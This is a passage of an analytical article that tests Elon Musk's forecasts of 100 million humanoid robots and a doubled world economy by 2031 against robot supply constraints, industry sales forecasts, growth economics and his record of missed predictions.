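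Actuators, the motors and gears that move each joint, would be harder to supply. If a humanoid has 30 of them, building 75 million robots a year would take more than two billion, and the small ones in the hand have to be precise and strong. Compact motors usually contain rare-earth magnets, about nine-tenths of which come from China. Musk said in April 2025 that Chinese export controls on magnets had affected Optimus production. Chinese robot makers are less exposed to these controls, so a dispute over magnets might slow Tesla's production much more than the world's.

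### Whether robots could build the rest

Musk expects robots to overcome limits like these by building more robots. Tesla and the American startup Figure AI both plan production lines where robots do some of the work, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*.

Some arithmetic shows why the idea appeals to him. Suppose building a humanoid, including all its parts, takes 1,000 hours of work, and a robot can do any of this work for 6,000 hours a year. Each robot could then make six more in a year, so the population would grow sevenfold annually. A million robots at the start of 2029 would become 100 million by about May 2031, Musk's deadline.

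In that calculation, however, the robots only build other robots for more than two years. They would also have to be as capable as people in every job from mining to chipmaking by the end of 2028, a year after Tesla hopes to make its first deliveries. If robots did 90% of the work, instead of the 10% to 20% that Musk guessed for Optimus in February, the same number of people could make ten times as many robots. Yearly output has to grow about 930-fold between 2026 and 2031, so even then manufacturers would need 93 times as many people.

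Technical and supply problems, rather than a shortage of workers, keep production low today. Carmakers already build about 90 million vehicles a year with human workers and ordinary industrial robots, and AgiBot expanded by finding suppliers in the car industry. Tesla still needs a hand that lasts, parts of consistent quality and software that can cope with unfamiliar tasks. More robots on the assembly line would not solve these problems, though they might provide training data for the software.

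AI that was much better than human engineers might design a stronger finger, or find a way for robots to learn from far less practice. This is the most plausible route to 100 million robots by 2031, and it makes Musk's robot forecast depend on his AI forecast. If AI overtook the best engineers in 2028, companies would have about three years to test its designs, equip factories, train suppliers and go from perhaps a million robots to 100 million.

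### What banks and research firms forecast

Professional forecasters expect rapid growth too, but on a completely different scale.

| Forecaster | Type of organisation | Forecast of yearly sales | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley | Investment bank | 446,000 in China by 2030, excluding robots for makers' own use | Shanghai Stock Exchange |
| Smart Analytics Global | Research firm | 500,000 by 2030 | TechRepublic |
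| IDC | Research firm | Over 510,000 by 2030 | IDC |
| Omdia | Research firm | Could pass 1 million by the early 2030s | Fortune |

Morgan Stanley's figure appears in an article on the Shanghai Stock Exchange's website (2026), and IDC published its own in *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026). Three of the four forecasts are close to half a million robots in 2030. On the slower of the two growth paths to 100 million, companies would have to sell 19 million that year, almost 40 times as many. *Humanoid robots 2026* (2026), by the management consultancy Roland Berger, describes a trillion-dollar market "with uncertain timing" in which software lags behind hardware.

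These organisations have little reason to forecast too low, because research firms sell their reports to the industry and banks earn fees when robot makers sell shares. Even so, their forecasts for 2026 have been too low. Morgan Stanley expected Chinese companies to sell around 28,000 humanoids this year, but by the end of September Counterpoint had counted more than 38,000 worldwide, almost all of them Chinese. IDC published its forecast in April, before it counted nearly 25,000 shipments in the first half. If the whole year comes to 50,000, growth would have to slow to about 80% a year for sales to be 510,000 in 2030.

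If the forecasts for 2030 are ten times too low, companies would sell 5 million humanoids that year. At the same growth rate, total sales would reach about 8 million by the end of 2030 and 22 million by the end of 2031. A total of a few million robots by Musk's deadline would fit the evidence better, and reaching it would still be one of the fastest expansions in manufacturing history.

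## A world economy twice its size

An economy that doubles in five years grows by 14.9% a year. At 3% a year, which is close to the world's present rate, doubling takes about 23 years.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects the world economy to grow by 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027, after 3.5% in 2025, according to a Chinese report on its October outlook (后, 2026, *IMF：全球经济增速较去年下调至3.1%，通胀风险重燃*). In April the IMF expected growth to settle at about 3.2% a year after 2027, and a chart in Our World in Data's *How fast is the global economy growing* shows the fund's growth projections levelling off through 2031. At these rates the world economy would be about 17% larger in 2031 than in 2026.

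A slow start would make a doubling by 2031 much harder. If growth in 2027 and 2028 matches the IMF's figures, the next three years would have to average 23%. If growth in 2029 is similar, 2030 and 2031 would have to average 35%. Economists often use 30% a year as the threshold for *explosive growth*, in which the world economy grows many times faster than it does today. Musk's forecast requires an average of 14.9%, about half that, but growth would probably have to pass 30% at some point for the economy to double by 2031.

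Large economies have come close to doubling in five years. China's economy grew by 79% between 1991 and 1996, its best five years since it opened to foreign trade, according to official figures. The American economy grew by 92% between 1939 and 1944. Some very small countries have grown much faster after discovering oil. Guyana, which has about 800,000 people, increased its output roughly fivefold between 2019 and 2024.

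| Yearly growth | Example | Growth over five years | Time to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2% | World, IMF projection for the medium term | 17% | 22 years |
| 4.9% | World, 1950 to 1973 | 27% | 14 years |
| 12.4% | China, 1991 to 1996 | 79% | 6 years |
| 14.0% | United States, 1939 to 1944 | 92% | 5.3 years |
| 14.9% | World, Musk's doubling by 2031 | 100% | 5 years |
| 30% | Common threshold for explosive growth | 271% | 2.6 years |

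None of these countries is a good model for the whole world. China could copy machines and methods from richer countries and sell its products to them. The world as a whole has nobody richer to copy and no outside customers. The United States began the war with millions of unemployed people and put them to work making weapons, which the government bought at any price. For the world economy to double by 2031, the average country would have to grow slightly faster than wartime America did.

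### Prices, currencies and the word "double"

The IMF's growth rates are adjusted for inflation, as they should be in a fair test of Musk's forecast. Without that adjustment, the economy would appear to double much sooner. The fund expects consumer prices worldwide to rise by 4.7% in 2026 and 4.1% in 2027. If prices rose by 4% a year and output by 3.2%, the money value of world output would double in just under ten years without any boost from AI. With 11% inflation, it would double in about five.

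Exchange rates can have a similar effect. Between 2002 and 2008, the world economy grew by more than 80% in current US dollars, according to World Bank figures, but by only about a third after inflation. Much of the difference came from the dollar's fall, which made everything produced in euros or yen look larger.

To combine economies that use different currencies, the IMF usually weights them by what their money can buy at home. The IMF's October *World Economic Outlook* (2026) also includes a table that uses market exchange rates. Market rates give more weight to rich countries, which tend to grow more slowly, so they usually produce a lower figure for world growth. The difference is typically around half a percentage point a year, which hardly matters for a forecast of 15% growth.

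Whether the economy is measured in dollars or in real output matters more. Dengi.ua's *1 Billion AI-Powered Robots and a Doubling of the Global Economy* quotes the economist Roman Komyza, who doubts that AI or robots will advance as fast as Musk expects. He still considers a doubling within five to seven years "perfectly achievable", citing growth in AI-based industries and the devaluation of the dollar. A weaker dollar could double the world economy as measured in dollars without increasing the goods and services people have.

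In late 2025, Musk predicted significant deflation, according to Fortune. If prices fell by 40% and total spending rose by only 20%, real output would double, since 1.2 divided by 0.6 is 2. Anyone looking only at total spending would miss most of that growth. Inflation-adjusted output is therefore the best test of whether the economy has doubled, regardless of which way prices move, although statisticians would struggle to measure it if AI kept replacing old products with better ones.

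### Software first, then robots

Musk's growth forecasts vary even more than his robot forecasts. On 24 December 2025 he wrote on X that double-digit growth was coming within 12 to 18 months and that triple-digit growth, which would at least double an economy every year, was possible in about five years. He said the triple-digit forecast depended on "applied intelligence" being a proxy for economic growth, and added that it should be. ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, took him to mean growth in the United States.

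By September, before his October podcast with Walter Isaacson, Musk had stopped treating AI and robots as equivalent. In his G20 speech he forecast that AI alone would enlarge the economy by only 20% to 30%, while humanoid robots could make it more than ten times larger, according to 每经网's *马斯克：AI或使全球经济规模增加20%至30%，2027年或面临15吉瓦电力缺口* (2026). In The Standard's version, robots would multiply the gain from AI by ten, which would make the economy three to four times its current size.

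On the podcast he went much further, suggesting that the economy might become a million times its present size if robots could also work in space, for example by building launchers on the Moon. Huxiu's translation and a Ukrainian summary, InternetUA's *Без грошей і роботи* (2026), both give this figure. A millionfold increase is about 20 doublings, which would take about a century even if the economy doubled every five years.

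These statements are mostly compatible, because the smaller percentage is for software and the larger multiples are for robots. But they support a doubling by 2031 only if there are enough robots by then. According to the World Economic Forum, Musk said at Davos that output is the number of robots times the average productivity of each.

If 100 million robots each did the work of five average workers, as Musk expects, they would add the equivalent of 500 million workers to the world's 3.6 billion, or 14%. If output rose by the same proportion, AI software added Musk's 20% to 30%, and ordinary growth continued at the IMF's rate, the economy would be 60% to 74% larger in 2031 than in 2026. Doubling it would take roughly 225 to 300 million robots, well above Musk's minimum for 2031 but below the billion he thought possible in May.

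This calculation is generous to Musk because it assumes that the robots are at work throughout the year and have all the tools, materials and customers they need. With five million robots, which is closer to what the industry seems likely to build, the extra labor would be less than 1%. AI software would then have to raise output by about 70% to double the economy by 2031, more than twice Musk's highest estimate of the software's effect.

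His longer-term figures have a similar gap. A billion robots, each doing the work of five people, would multiply the world's labor by about 2.4. To make the economy ten times larger, there would have to be several billion of them, or each would have to do far more work.

### Growth that feeds on itself

Some economists think calculations like these leave out the most important effect of AI, which is that a growing economy could produce its own workers. A company that doubles its machines today usually can't double its output, because it has the same number of people to run them. If labor and machines contribute to output in the usual proportions, doubling the machines alone raises output by about a quarter. If robots and AI could do all the work, the company could double its workers along with its machines, and output would double too.

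How fast Musk's "infinite money glitch" could expand such an economy would depend on how quickly a robot paid for itself. Suppose a robot and its equipment cost $100,000 and produce $50,000 worth of goods a year, after power, repairs and eventual replacement. If the owners spend half of that on more robots, the number of robots grows by 25% a year and doubles in about three years. If each robot produces only $20,000 a year, growth falls to 10% and doubling takes about seven years.

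So far this gives fast but steady growth. Growth accelerates if AI also does research, because an invention can improve every factory at once. Doubling the number of factories doubles output, and better designs increase it further. The larger output funds more research, which raises the growth rate again.

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2023) set out this argument in *Explosive growth from AI automation*. They point out that a similar cycle ran for much of human history, when more food supported more people, who had more ideas, some of which produced more food. The cycle weakened when people in richer countries began having fewer children. AI could restart it, because companies can build more computers as soon as they can afford them.

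They also reviewed the main objections, including regulation, shortages of physical resources and the difficulty of automating some work. They concluded that explosive growth was plausible if AI could replace human labor across the economy, but that high confidence in it was unwarranted.

Epoch AI later turned the argument into a computer model, described in *GATE* (2025). In the model, investment buys chips and better algorithms, which allow AI to do a larger share of the economy's tasks. This raises output, which provides more money to invest. Very rapid construction is expensive in the model, which limits how quickly the economy can add chips. Nobody knows how much computing is needed to automate all work, so users can change that amount, and their choice has a large effect on when growth takes off.

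With a deadline of 2031, an industry's starting size matters almost as much as its growth rate. If the combined yearly revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI, about $105 billion, tripled every year, it would reach about $26 trillion in five years, in the middle of Musk's range for digital AI. Revenue understates what AI contributes, but the example suggests how long even very fast growth takes to affect an economy of more than $100 trillion. The robot industry has more growing to do, since it is only starting to make useful machines.

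### The tasks that stay slow

Other economists doubt that AI and robots will replace all human labor soon, and argue that the work still done by people will limit economic growth. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones made this case in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). They built on William Baumol's observation in the 1960s that industries with rapidly rising productivity tend to become a smaller part of the economy. For example, machines have made food so cheap that farms now produce only about 1% of America's output, so better tractors barely affect the total.

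Suppose an economy makes only houses. Each house requires 100 tasks, and 1,000 people, with ten assigned to each task, build 100 houses a year. AI then learns to do 90 of the tasks instantly and for free. At first, the economy still builds 100 houses a year, because the 100 people doing the other ten tasks work no faster than before. The 900 people who did the automated tasks have nothing to do.

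Output rises only as those 900 people learn the remaining tasks. If 100 of them learn within five years, the economy doubles to 200 houses a year. If all 900 eventually do, output reaches 1,000 houses a year and stops growing until someone finds a faster way to do the last ten tasks. Automating 90% of the work therefore raises output at most tenfold, even though AI does its share infinitely fast.

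The example overstates how much slow steps hold back a real economy, since builders can often change the design of a house to avoid them. But it also assumes that a redundant architect can become a good electrician, which makes the problem look smaller than it is. Jones calls the slow tasks *weak links*, after the saying that a chain is only as strong as its weakest link.

A doubling is still possible with weak links, since a tenfold gain is five times what Musk's forecast requires. The ceiling also rises quickly as AI takes over the last few tasks. If AI does a share s of the work, output can grow to at most 1/(1 − s) times its original level, so the ceiling is tenfold at 90%, twentyfold at 95% and a hundredfold at 99%. At 100% there is no ceiling, and the economy behaves as Erdil and Besiroglu describe. Aghion and colleagues accept this, and their paper includes cases of explosive growth.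 The main disagreement is about how soon machines will be able to do the last tasks and whether people will let them.

Musk's estimate for digital AI is itself a weak-link argument, because he expects software to achieve little without robots to do physical work. By the same formula, an economy can gain at most 20% to 30% when AI does 17% to 23% of the work and people do the rest as before. Weak-link economists would agree with him about software, but they would expect robots to run into the same problem a little later, when they could do most but not all of the jobs in a factory or hospital.

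In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti tried to measure how strong these limits are. They studied how automation had contributed to American growth, then built a model in which machines gradually take over both production and research. Growth in their model speeds up slowly for 75 years. By 2040 output is only 4% higher than it would have been without the acceleration, and by 2060 it is 19% higher.

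The model is fitted to a history that includes the effects of electricity, computers and other inventions whose makers promised a great deal. This is a strength, but it may also be the model's main weakness. Earlier machines automated one kind of task at a time, and people had to design each of them. If AI can learn many kinds of work at once and speed up its own development, the past rate of automation will be a poor guide. The model cannot test whether this will happen.

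### An estimate from 2024

The best-known low estimate, now mainly of historical interest, comes from *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), in which the economist Daron Acemoglu calculated that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% in total over ten years. He started with the share of work that AI could affect, about 20%, and assumed that companies would find it profitable to automate 23% of that within the decade, or 4.6% of all work. He then multiplied this by an average cost saving of 14.4% to get 0.66%.

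Acemoglu took the cost saving from two experiments with early AI assistants, one on writing and the other on customer support. He was estimating the effect of tools like those and left out the possibility that AI would transform science. Models can now finish programming tasks that take a skilled person days, so his figure is of little use for predicting the effect of the AI that Musk has in mind.

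Aghion and Simon Bunel replied to Acemoglu in *AI and Growth* (2024). They kept his method but read the evidence on exposure, adoption and cost savings differently. Their median estimate was that AI would raise annual productivity growth by 0.68 percentage points, adding about as much in one year as Acemoglu expected in ten. With that much extra growth, the world economy would double in about 18 years instead of 22.

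Assuming larger cost savings would not be enough to raise Acemoglu's estimate to Musk's. Labor makes up a little over half the cost of the work Acemoglu considered, so even if companies automated all the affected work and paid nothing for the AI, his method would give a gain of only about 11%. The list of affected work matters far more. Researchers drew it up in 2023 by judging what the language models of the time could help with, and they did not include work that only robots could do.

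### What American growth in 2026 can reveal

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, Axios reported. This is fast for a rich country, but it covers only three months, in which output rose by about 1.1%. To double in five years, an economy has to grow by 3.5% every quarter. The IMF expects American growth of 2.3% in both 2026 and 2027.

Much of the growth from AI so far has come from building it. Building a data centre adds to output whether or not its computers later prove useful. The chips add less to American growth than their cost suggests, because America imports many of them and imports do not count as domestic output. South Korea, which makes memory chips, benefits from the same spending, and the IMF expects its economy to grow by 3.3% this year.

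The fund therefore treats AI mainly as a source of demand for now, and leaves open whether AI will also raise productivity enough to increase what the world can produce. It warns that investment could fall sharply if companies lower their expectations of AI's profits, and that energy shortages could weaken the boom. Either would reduce growth even if AI kept improving.

Productivity is a better place to look for the effects of using AI. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026) that output per hour was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier, a growth rate near the low end of its range over the past two years. At that rate, output per hour would take 33 years to double. The figure shows no sudden acceleration, but it also reflects other influences on productivity, such as changes in who is working and how busy businesses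 are.

New technology has also been slow to show up in these statistics before. The economist Robert Solow said in 1987 that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity figures. American productivity growth roughly doubled after 1995, when companies had reorganised their work around computers and networks. Slow growth in 1990 would have been a poor reason to rule out that acceleration, although the acceleration was far from explosive.

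A small effect that doubles every year would be almost impossible to detect at this stage. Suppose AI adds 0.3 percentage points to world growth in 2026. Statisticians often revise their first estimates by more than that, so nobody could reliably tell whether the effect was going to grow. If it then doubled every year, it would reach 9.6 points in 2031, and with 3% from everything else, total growth that year would be almost 13%. Even on that path, the world economy would be only about 40% larger in 2031 than in 2026.

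## Musk's past forecasts and his financial interest

In July Musk told The Economist that people did not realise "that what I'm saying will come to pass". He has predicted since at least 2020 that AI will soon overtake people, and the deadlines for two of those predictions have passed.

### His AI forecasts since 2020

In July 2020, Musk told The New York Times that AI would be "vastly smarter than humans" in less than five years, The Independent reported. In 2022 he gave a later date, telling Twitter co-founder Jack Dorsey that AGI would most likely arrive by 2029, according to Fortune (2022).

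By April 2024 Musk had brought his dates forward. *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* (Morris, 2024) quotes his guess that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year". Musk added that it would be smarter than every human within five years. He presumably meant all humans combined, because he had just given a much earlier date for any one person. Quartz reported that in the same interview he defined AGI as AI "smarter than the smartest human" and expected it within two years.

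Founderboat, a site that summarises talks by company founders, reports that in June 2025 Musk thought digital superintelligence could arrive as soon as 2025 or 2026. "As soon as" gives only an earliest date, so this forecast is hard to prove wrong.

| Made | Forecast | Due | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | AI vastly smarter than humans | July 2025 | Missed |
| Mid-2022 | AGI, most likely | 2029 | Not yet due |
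| April 2024 | AI smarter than any one person | Around the end of 2025 | Missed |
| April 2024 | AI smarter than everyone | April 2029 | Not yet due |
| June 2025 | Digital superintelligence | 2025 or 2026 at the earliest | No deadline to miss |
| January 2026 | AI smarter than any one person | End of 2026, or 2027 at the latest | Depends on the definition |
| January 2026 | AI smarter than all of humanity | 2030 or 2031 | Not yet due |

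Musk's own words show that he missed the first two deadlines. In January 2026, NDTV quoted him as saying that AI smarter than any human "might" exist by the end of the year, so in his view it did not exist at the end of 2025.

His dates have mostly moved later as time has passed, but not always.

| Milestone | Earlier forecast | Later forecast | Time between forecasts | Change in the date | Change per year elapsed |
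|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI far ahead of people | July 2020, for July 2025 | April 2024, for April 2029 | 45 months | 45 months later | 12 months later |
| AGI | Mid-2022, for 2029 | April 2024, for the end of 2025 | 22 months | Up to 4 years earlier | About 2 years earlier |
| Smarter than any one person | April 2024, for the end of 2025 | January 2026, for the end of 2026 or 2027 | 21 months | 12 to 24 months later | 7 to 14 months later |
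| Smarter than everyone | April 2024, for April 2029 | July 2026, for July 2031 | 27 months | 27 months later | 12 months later |

The first row is the least certain, since in 2020 Musk did not say whether he meant individuals or humanity as a whole. The last row compares forecasts of the same event. Since 2024 he has kept his date for AI overtaking everyone five years away, so it has moved a year later with each year that passed. The date seemed stable during 2026 only because a few months is too short a time to notice the change.

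### The forecast that is due now

Whether AI is already smarter than any one person, as Musk forecast at Davos for 2026 or 2027, depends on what "smarter" means.

"Smarter" could mean knowing more about more subjects. Musk seems to have had this in mind in July 2025, when he called xAI's new model Grok 4 "smarter than almost all graduate students in all disciplines simultaneously" (Hetzner, 2025, *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*). On this definition the forecast has probably come true. No single person could score 74% on Humanity's Last Exam, because its questions come from too many specialities. The forecast also looks right if "smarter" means solving problems that the best specialists could not, since AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis.

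If AI has to beat the best person at every intellectual task, the forecast has not come true and almost certainly won't by the end of December. In November, the newest models still fell short of the standard Epoch AI sets for its own employees. The outcome is less certain for the deadline at the end of 2027. The AI Futures Project gives a 35% to 65% chance that something close to AI that beats the best person at every intellectual task will exist by then.

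Musk's remarks about Grok suggest that he does not think it has happened either. In September someone asked him on X how close Grok 4.8 was to AGI, and he answered that Grok 5 would be AGI, according to IT之家's *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026). If he still defines AGI as he did in 2024, his answer implies that no version of Grok was then smarter than the smartest human. His answer covered only his own models, but he also ranked them below his rivals' best.

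### Grok and its rivals

Grok has sometimes been among the leading AI models. In August, Grok 4.6 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 tied for first place on an index of agent tasks from the testing company Artificial Analysis, each scoring 59, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok 4.6 ties Claude Opus 5 atop the Agentic AI benchmark* (2026).

In September Musk said Grok 4.7 was about as good as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.0 but not as good as Opus 5.1. He thought Grok 4.9 might match the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Grok 5 might surpass everything then available. On 10 November he admitted that Grok 4.8, which xAI had still not released, was "not as good" as the newer Opus 5.5. He called Opus 5.5 a masterpiece and predicted that Grok 5 could overtake it within months, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026).

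Musk's September forecast could come true if Grok 5 surpasses every model that existed then, even if it trails models that rivals have released since, such as Claude Fable 5.2. His forecast for 2031 doesn't depend on Grok, because any company's AI could fulfil it. But his prediction for Grok 5 can be checked within months, which will show how well he can forecast AI that his own staff are building.

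### Self-driving cars and Mars

Musk's longest series of missed dates concerns self-driving cars. Greenberg and M. recount in *How good is Elon Musk at predicting the future?* that in 2014 he was confident a Tesla would be able to drive from a motorway entrance to an exit in less than a year without the driver touching the controls. He also expected a Tesla to cross the United States with no human intervention by 2017, according to Jalopnik's *Keep Track Of Elon Musk's Broken Promises And Bad Predictions*.

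In 2019 Musk said, "I feel very confident predicting autonomous robotaxis for Tesla next year," according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's Worst Predictions and Broken Promises of the Past 15 Years*. He aimed to have a million self-driving Teslas on the road by 2020. In July 2025 he expected Tesla's robotaxis to cover half the American population by the end of the year, but they covered only Austin, Texas, according to *Here's everything Elon Musk promised in 2025*.

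For more than a decade, Musk usually said full self-driving was about a year away, much as he has kept saying that AI smarter than humanity is five years away. By June 2026 Tesla was offering driverless rides in parts of Texas, NDTV reported, though most of its cars still could not drive themselves. A forecast for the following year had taken six or seven years to come partly true. Musk's repeated postponements are a reason to doubt his dates, but they do not show that what he predicts is impossible.

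Musk defends himself in much the same way. SouthGATV's *Elon Musk sets bold goals. But has he delivered?* reported that he said at a Tesla event, "Sometimes I'm not on time," and added that he gets it done. One test of that defence will be his 2011 forecast that SpaceX could reach Mars in about ten years, or 15 to 20 in the worst case. The end of that range is 2031, the same year as his AI forecast.

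### Rockets that land

Reusable rockets are Musk's best evidence that he can see possibilities others dismiss. SpaceX landed the first stage of an orbital rocket in December 2015, and by the end of March 2026 its Falcon 9 had made more than 570 successful landings, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The company says the cost of reaching orbit is now about 85% below the historical average, even though it still throws away the upper stage on every flight.

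A few of his projects have also finished early. Tesla delivered its first Model Y cars in March 2020, about six months ahead of the date it had given a year before. The Model Y was built largely from the parts of an existing car, so Tesla already knew how to do most of the work. Musk's record is worse when the main part still has to be invented, as with self-driving software or the hand of the Optimus robot, and AI that surpasses humanity also has to be invented.

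### How often he is right

Two systematic counts show Musk's record better than a list of famous failures does. For one, Greenberg and M. searched X and news stories and used an AI research tool to find predictions whose deadlines had passed. They left out trivial predictions and those that Musk could easily make come true himself. Seven of the remaining 43 (16%) came true on time.

In June 2026, The New York Times published a much larger count, *Elon Musk Has Delivered on Few of His Hundreds of Public Business Goals*. Grind, Ewing and colleagues identified 602 business goals in more than 69,000 posts and public comments over 15 years. NDTV reports their results.

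| Outcome | Share of the 602 goals |
|---|---|
| Met on time | 19% |
| Met late or never | 35% |
| Impossible to verify | 33% |
| Not yet due | 13% |

The 19% figure understates his record because it is a share of all the goals, including those in the last two rows, whose outcomes are unknown. Among goals with known outcomes, he met about 35% on time. That is twice the rate in the smaller count, probably in part because the Times included ordinary business goals that Greenberg and M. would have considered too easy.

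The Times also found that his record had worsened. He met nearly three-quarters of the goals he set in 2015 but fewer than half of those he set in 2020, according to The Daily Beast. FlowingData (2026) notes that the number of goals he achieves each year has changed little in the past five years, while the number he misses seems to be rising.

Musk wrote in 2024 that he generally aims for the date he has a 50% chance of meeting, so that half his predictions should come true late and half early. If each of the 43 predictions had an even chance and they were independent, the odds of seven or fewer coming true on time would be about 1 in 220,000. They are not fully independent, because one problem with self-driving software can make several of them wrong at once, but bad luck alone cannot plausibly explain why so few came true on time.

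Neither count provides much direct evidence about Musk's AI predictions. Greenberg and M. found only one AI prediction whose deadline had passed, and it was wrong. They also point out that a low success rate may be respectable if the predictions were difficult, just as hitting a distant moving target one time in six could be good archery.

### Late is different from wrong

How often Musk's late predictions eventually come true matters most for the 2031 forecast. The Times grouped "late" with "never", and Greenberg and M. scored only whether he met the deadline, so neither figure can be used to estimate the chance that AI will eventually surpass humanity.

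Musk's April 2024 forecast offers a rough way to adjust his 2031 date. If AI surpasses any one person at the end of 2027, that will have taken about 44 months instead of the 20 he expected, or just over twice as long. Stretching the five years from May 2026 by the same factor would move the date to about 2037. One forecast is weak evidence for a correction, especially as it has not yet come true. But 2037 is also well within the range of 2031 to 2041 implied by Todd's finding that AI company leaders' forecasts typically took one to three times as long to come true as the leaders expected.

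Musk's missed dates may also turn out to be closer to the truth than more cautious forecasts. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, the median AI researcher expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people in 2060. If machines reached that point in 2030, Musk's 2020 forecast would have been five years too early and the researchers' forecast 30 years too late. A forecaster who is always early looks worst just before the event and much better afterwards, so Musk's record is hard to judge now.

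His predictions about Tesla and SpaceX also depended on how fast his own employees worked, whereas AI could surpass humanity even if every project at his companies ran late. Because he has often been wrong about dates, his choice of 2031 adds little to the evidence for that date. His record is not evidence against the forecast, though, since it gives no reason to think that AI progress will stop.

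### What he owns

Musk gave the Forbes interview 25 days before SpaceX shares began trading. The company raised $75 billion by selling 555,555,555 shares at $135 each, according to SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Pricing of Initial Public Offering* (2026). The banks running the sale then used their option to buy another 83 million shares (SpaceX, 2026), bringing the total raised to about $86 billion.

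Musk held roughly 5 billion SpaceX shares, worth about $700 billion at the valuation expected before the share sale, according to Fortune (2026). SpaceX's filing put his share of the votes at about 82% after the sale, enough to control the company. The Economist reported that SpaceX's value reached $2.6 trillion within days and had fallen to $1.6 trillion by late July. That fall cost Musk nearly $400 billion on paper, so changes in what investors expect from his companies can greatly affect his wealth.

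A large part of that expectation concerns AI. SpaceX completed its purchase of xAI on 2 February, in a deal that valued xAI at about $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion, according to The Next Web (2026). But the AI business lost $1.2 billion in 2025, while the Starlink satellite service made adjusted profits of $7.1 billion, Semafor reported. Investors who put a high value on the AI business were therefore counting on future profits.

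SpaceX's filing estimates the market for AI at $26.5 trillion, which is within the $20 trillion to $30 trillion a year that Musk expects digital AI to add to the economy. The match supports his forecast less than it seems to, because the filing's figure measures how much business exists to compete for, not how much AI will earn. About $22.7 trillion of it is an outside estimate of the whole digital economy in 2026, including cloud services and cybersecurity. Another $760 billion assumes that everyone in the world aged ten or over pays for an AI subscription.

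Elsewhere the filing is much more cautious than Musk. It cites an estimate by the research organisation RAND that the world's data centres will need 235 gigawatts in 2030, about 165 for AI. In February Musk had said that within five years SpaceX alone might launch a few hundred gigawatts of AI computing every year. Investors can sue over misleading statements in a prospectus, so a company has good reason to use more cautious estimates there.

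Tesla's shareholders approved a second large incentive for Musk on 6 November 2025, with 77% of votes in favour, excluding abstentions, according to Tesla's *Form 8-K* (2025). The award consists of about 424 million shares, or 12% of the company, in 12 equal parts. Meridian (2025), a pay consultancy, valued the shares at $141.5 billion on the day of the grant. To earn each part, Musk must meet one goal for Tesla's market value and one for its operations. The value goals run from $2 trillion to $8.5 trillion, and the operational goals include a million robots, robotaxis, 20 million vehicles and 10 million paid self-driving subscriptions.

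The award's goal of a million robots is 1% of the 100 million humanoids that Musk expects to exist by 2031. Yet a Tesla representative called the award's goals ambitious in an interview that the company filed with American regulators before the vote. The two figures are not contradictory, because other manufacturers would build many of the 100 million. But if Tesla considers a million robots difficult, it is reasonable to be sceptical of a forecast a hundred times larger.

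According to Fortune, SpaceX will give Musk another billion shares if the company reaches a value of $7.5 trillion and a million people live in a permanent colony on Mars.

### How much the interest explains

Musk benefits when people believe his forecasts. Investors who expect AI and robots to transform the economy by 2031 will pay more for SpaceX and Tesla shares than investors who expect this in 2050. The timing of some forecasts fits this motive. Morris notes that in April 2024, when Musk moved his date for AGI forward by several years, xAI was trying to raise billions at a valuation of up to $18 billion.

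But ChatGPT came out between his 2022 and 2024 forecasts, and many people with nothing to sell also moved their dates earlier. The median date in AI Impacts' surveys moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. Musk also gave a five-year forecast in July 2020, about three years before he launched xAI. Tesla was already selling self-driving software then, so he had some financial interest, but he had much less to gain from a general belief in AI.

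The count by Greenberg and M. allows another rough test of whether salesmanship caused most of Musk's errors. If it did, he should do much better on subjects outside his businesses. Five of the 33 predictions about his own companies (15%) came true on time, as did two of the ten on other subjects, such as COVID and society. The second group is too small to prove much, but it gives no sign that he forecasts accurately when he has nothing to sell. He may expect everything to happen sooner than it does. In 2012, for example, he predicted that China's property market would collapse before long, and the crisis came about nine years later.

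Musk also says things that are bad for business. He told The Economist in July that people would probably not control AI in ten years, and that the technology could take him from "exhilaration to terror" in a single day. At the launch of Grok 4 he called the speed of AI's progress "a little terrifying", Hetzner reported. Warnings like these may still help to sell AI, because a product that could overpower humanity must be very capable. His praise for Opus 5.5 is harder to explain as marketing, because telling customers and shareholders that a rival's model is better than his own next one has no obvious commercial benefit.

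Musk's financial interest is therefore a reason to look for evidence from people who do not share it. There is much more of this evidence for his AI forecast than for his robot forecast. METR, which owns no SpaceX shares, measures AI's progress, and some researchers who want AI development to slow down expect superhuman AI even sooner than he does. Tesla will reward Musk for building the first million robots, and the case for 100 million rests almost entirely on him. Even banks and research firms that would profit from a boom expect sales of only about half a million humanoids in 2030.
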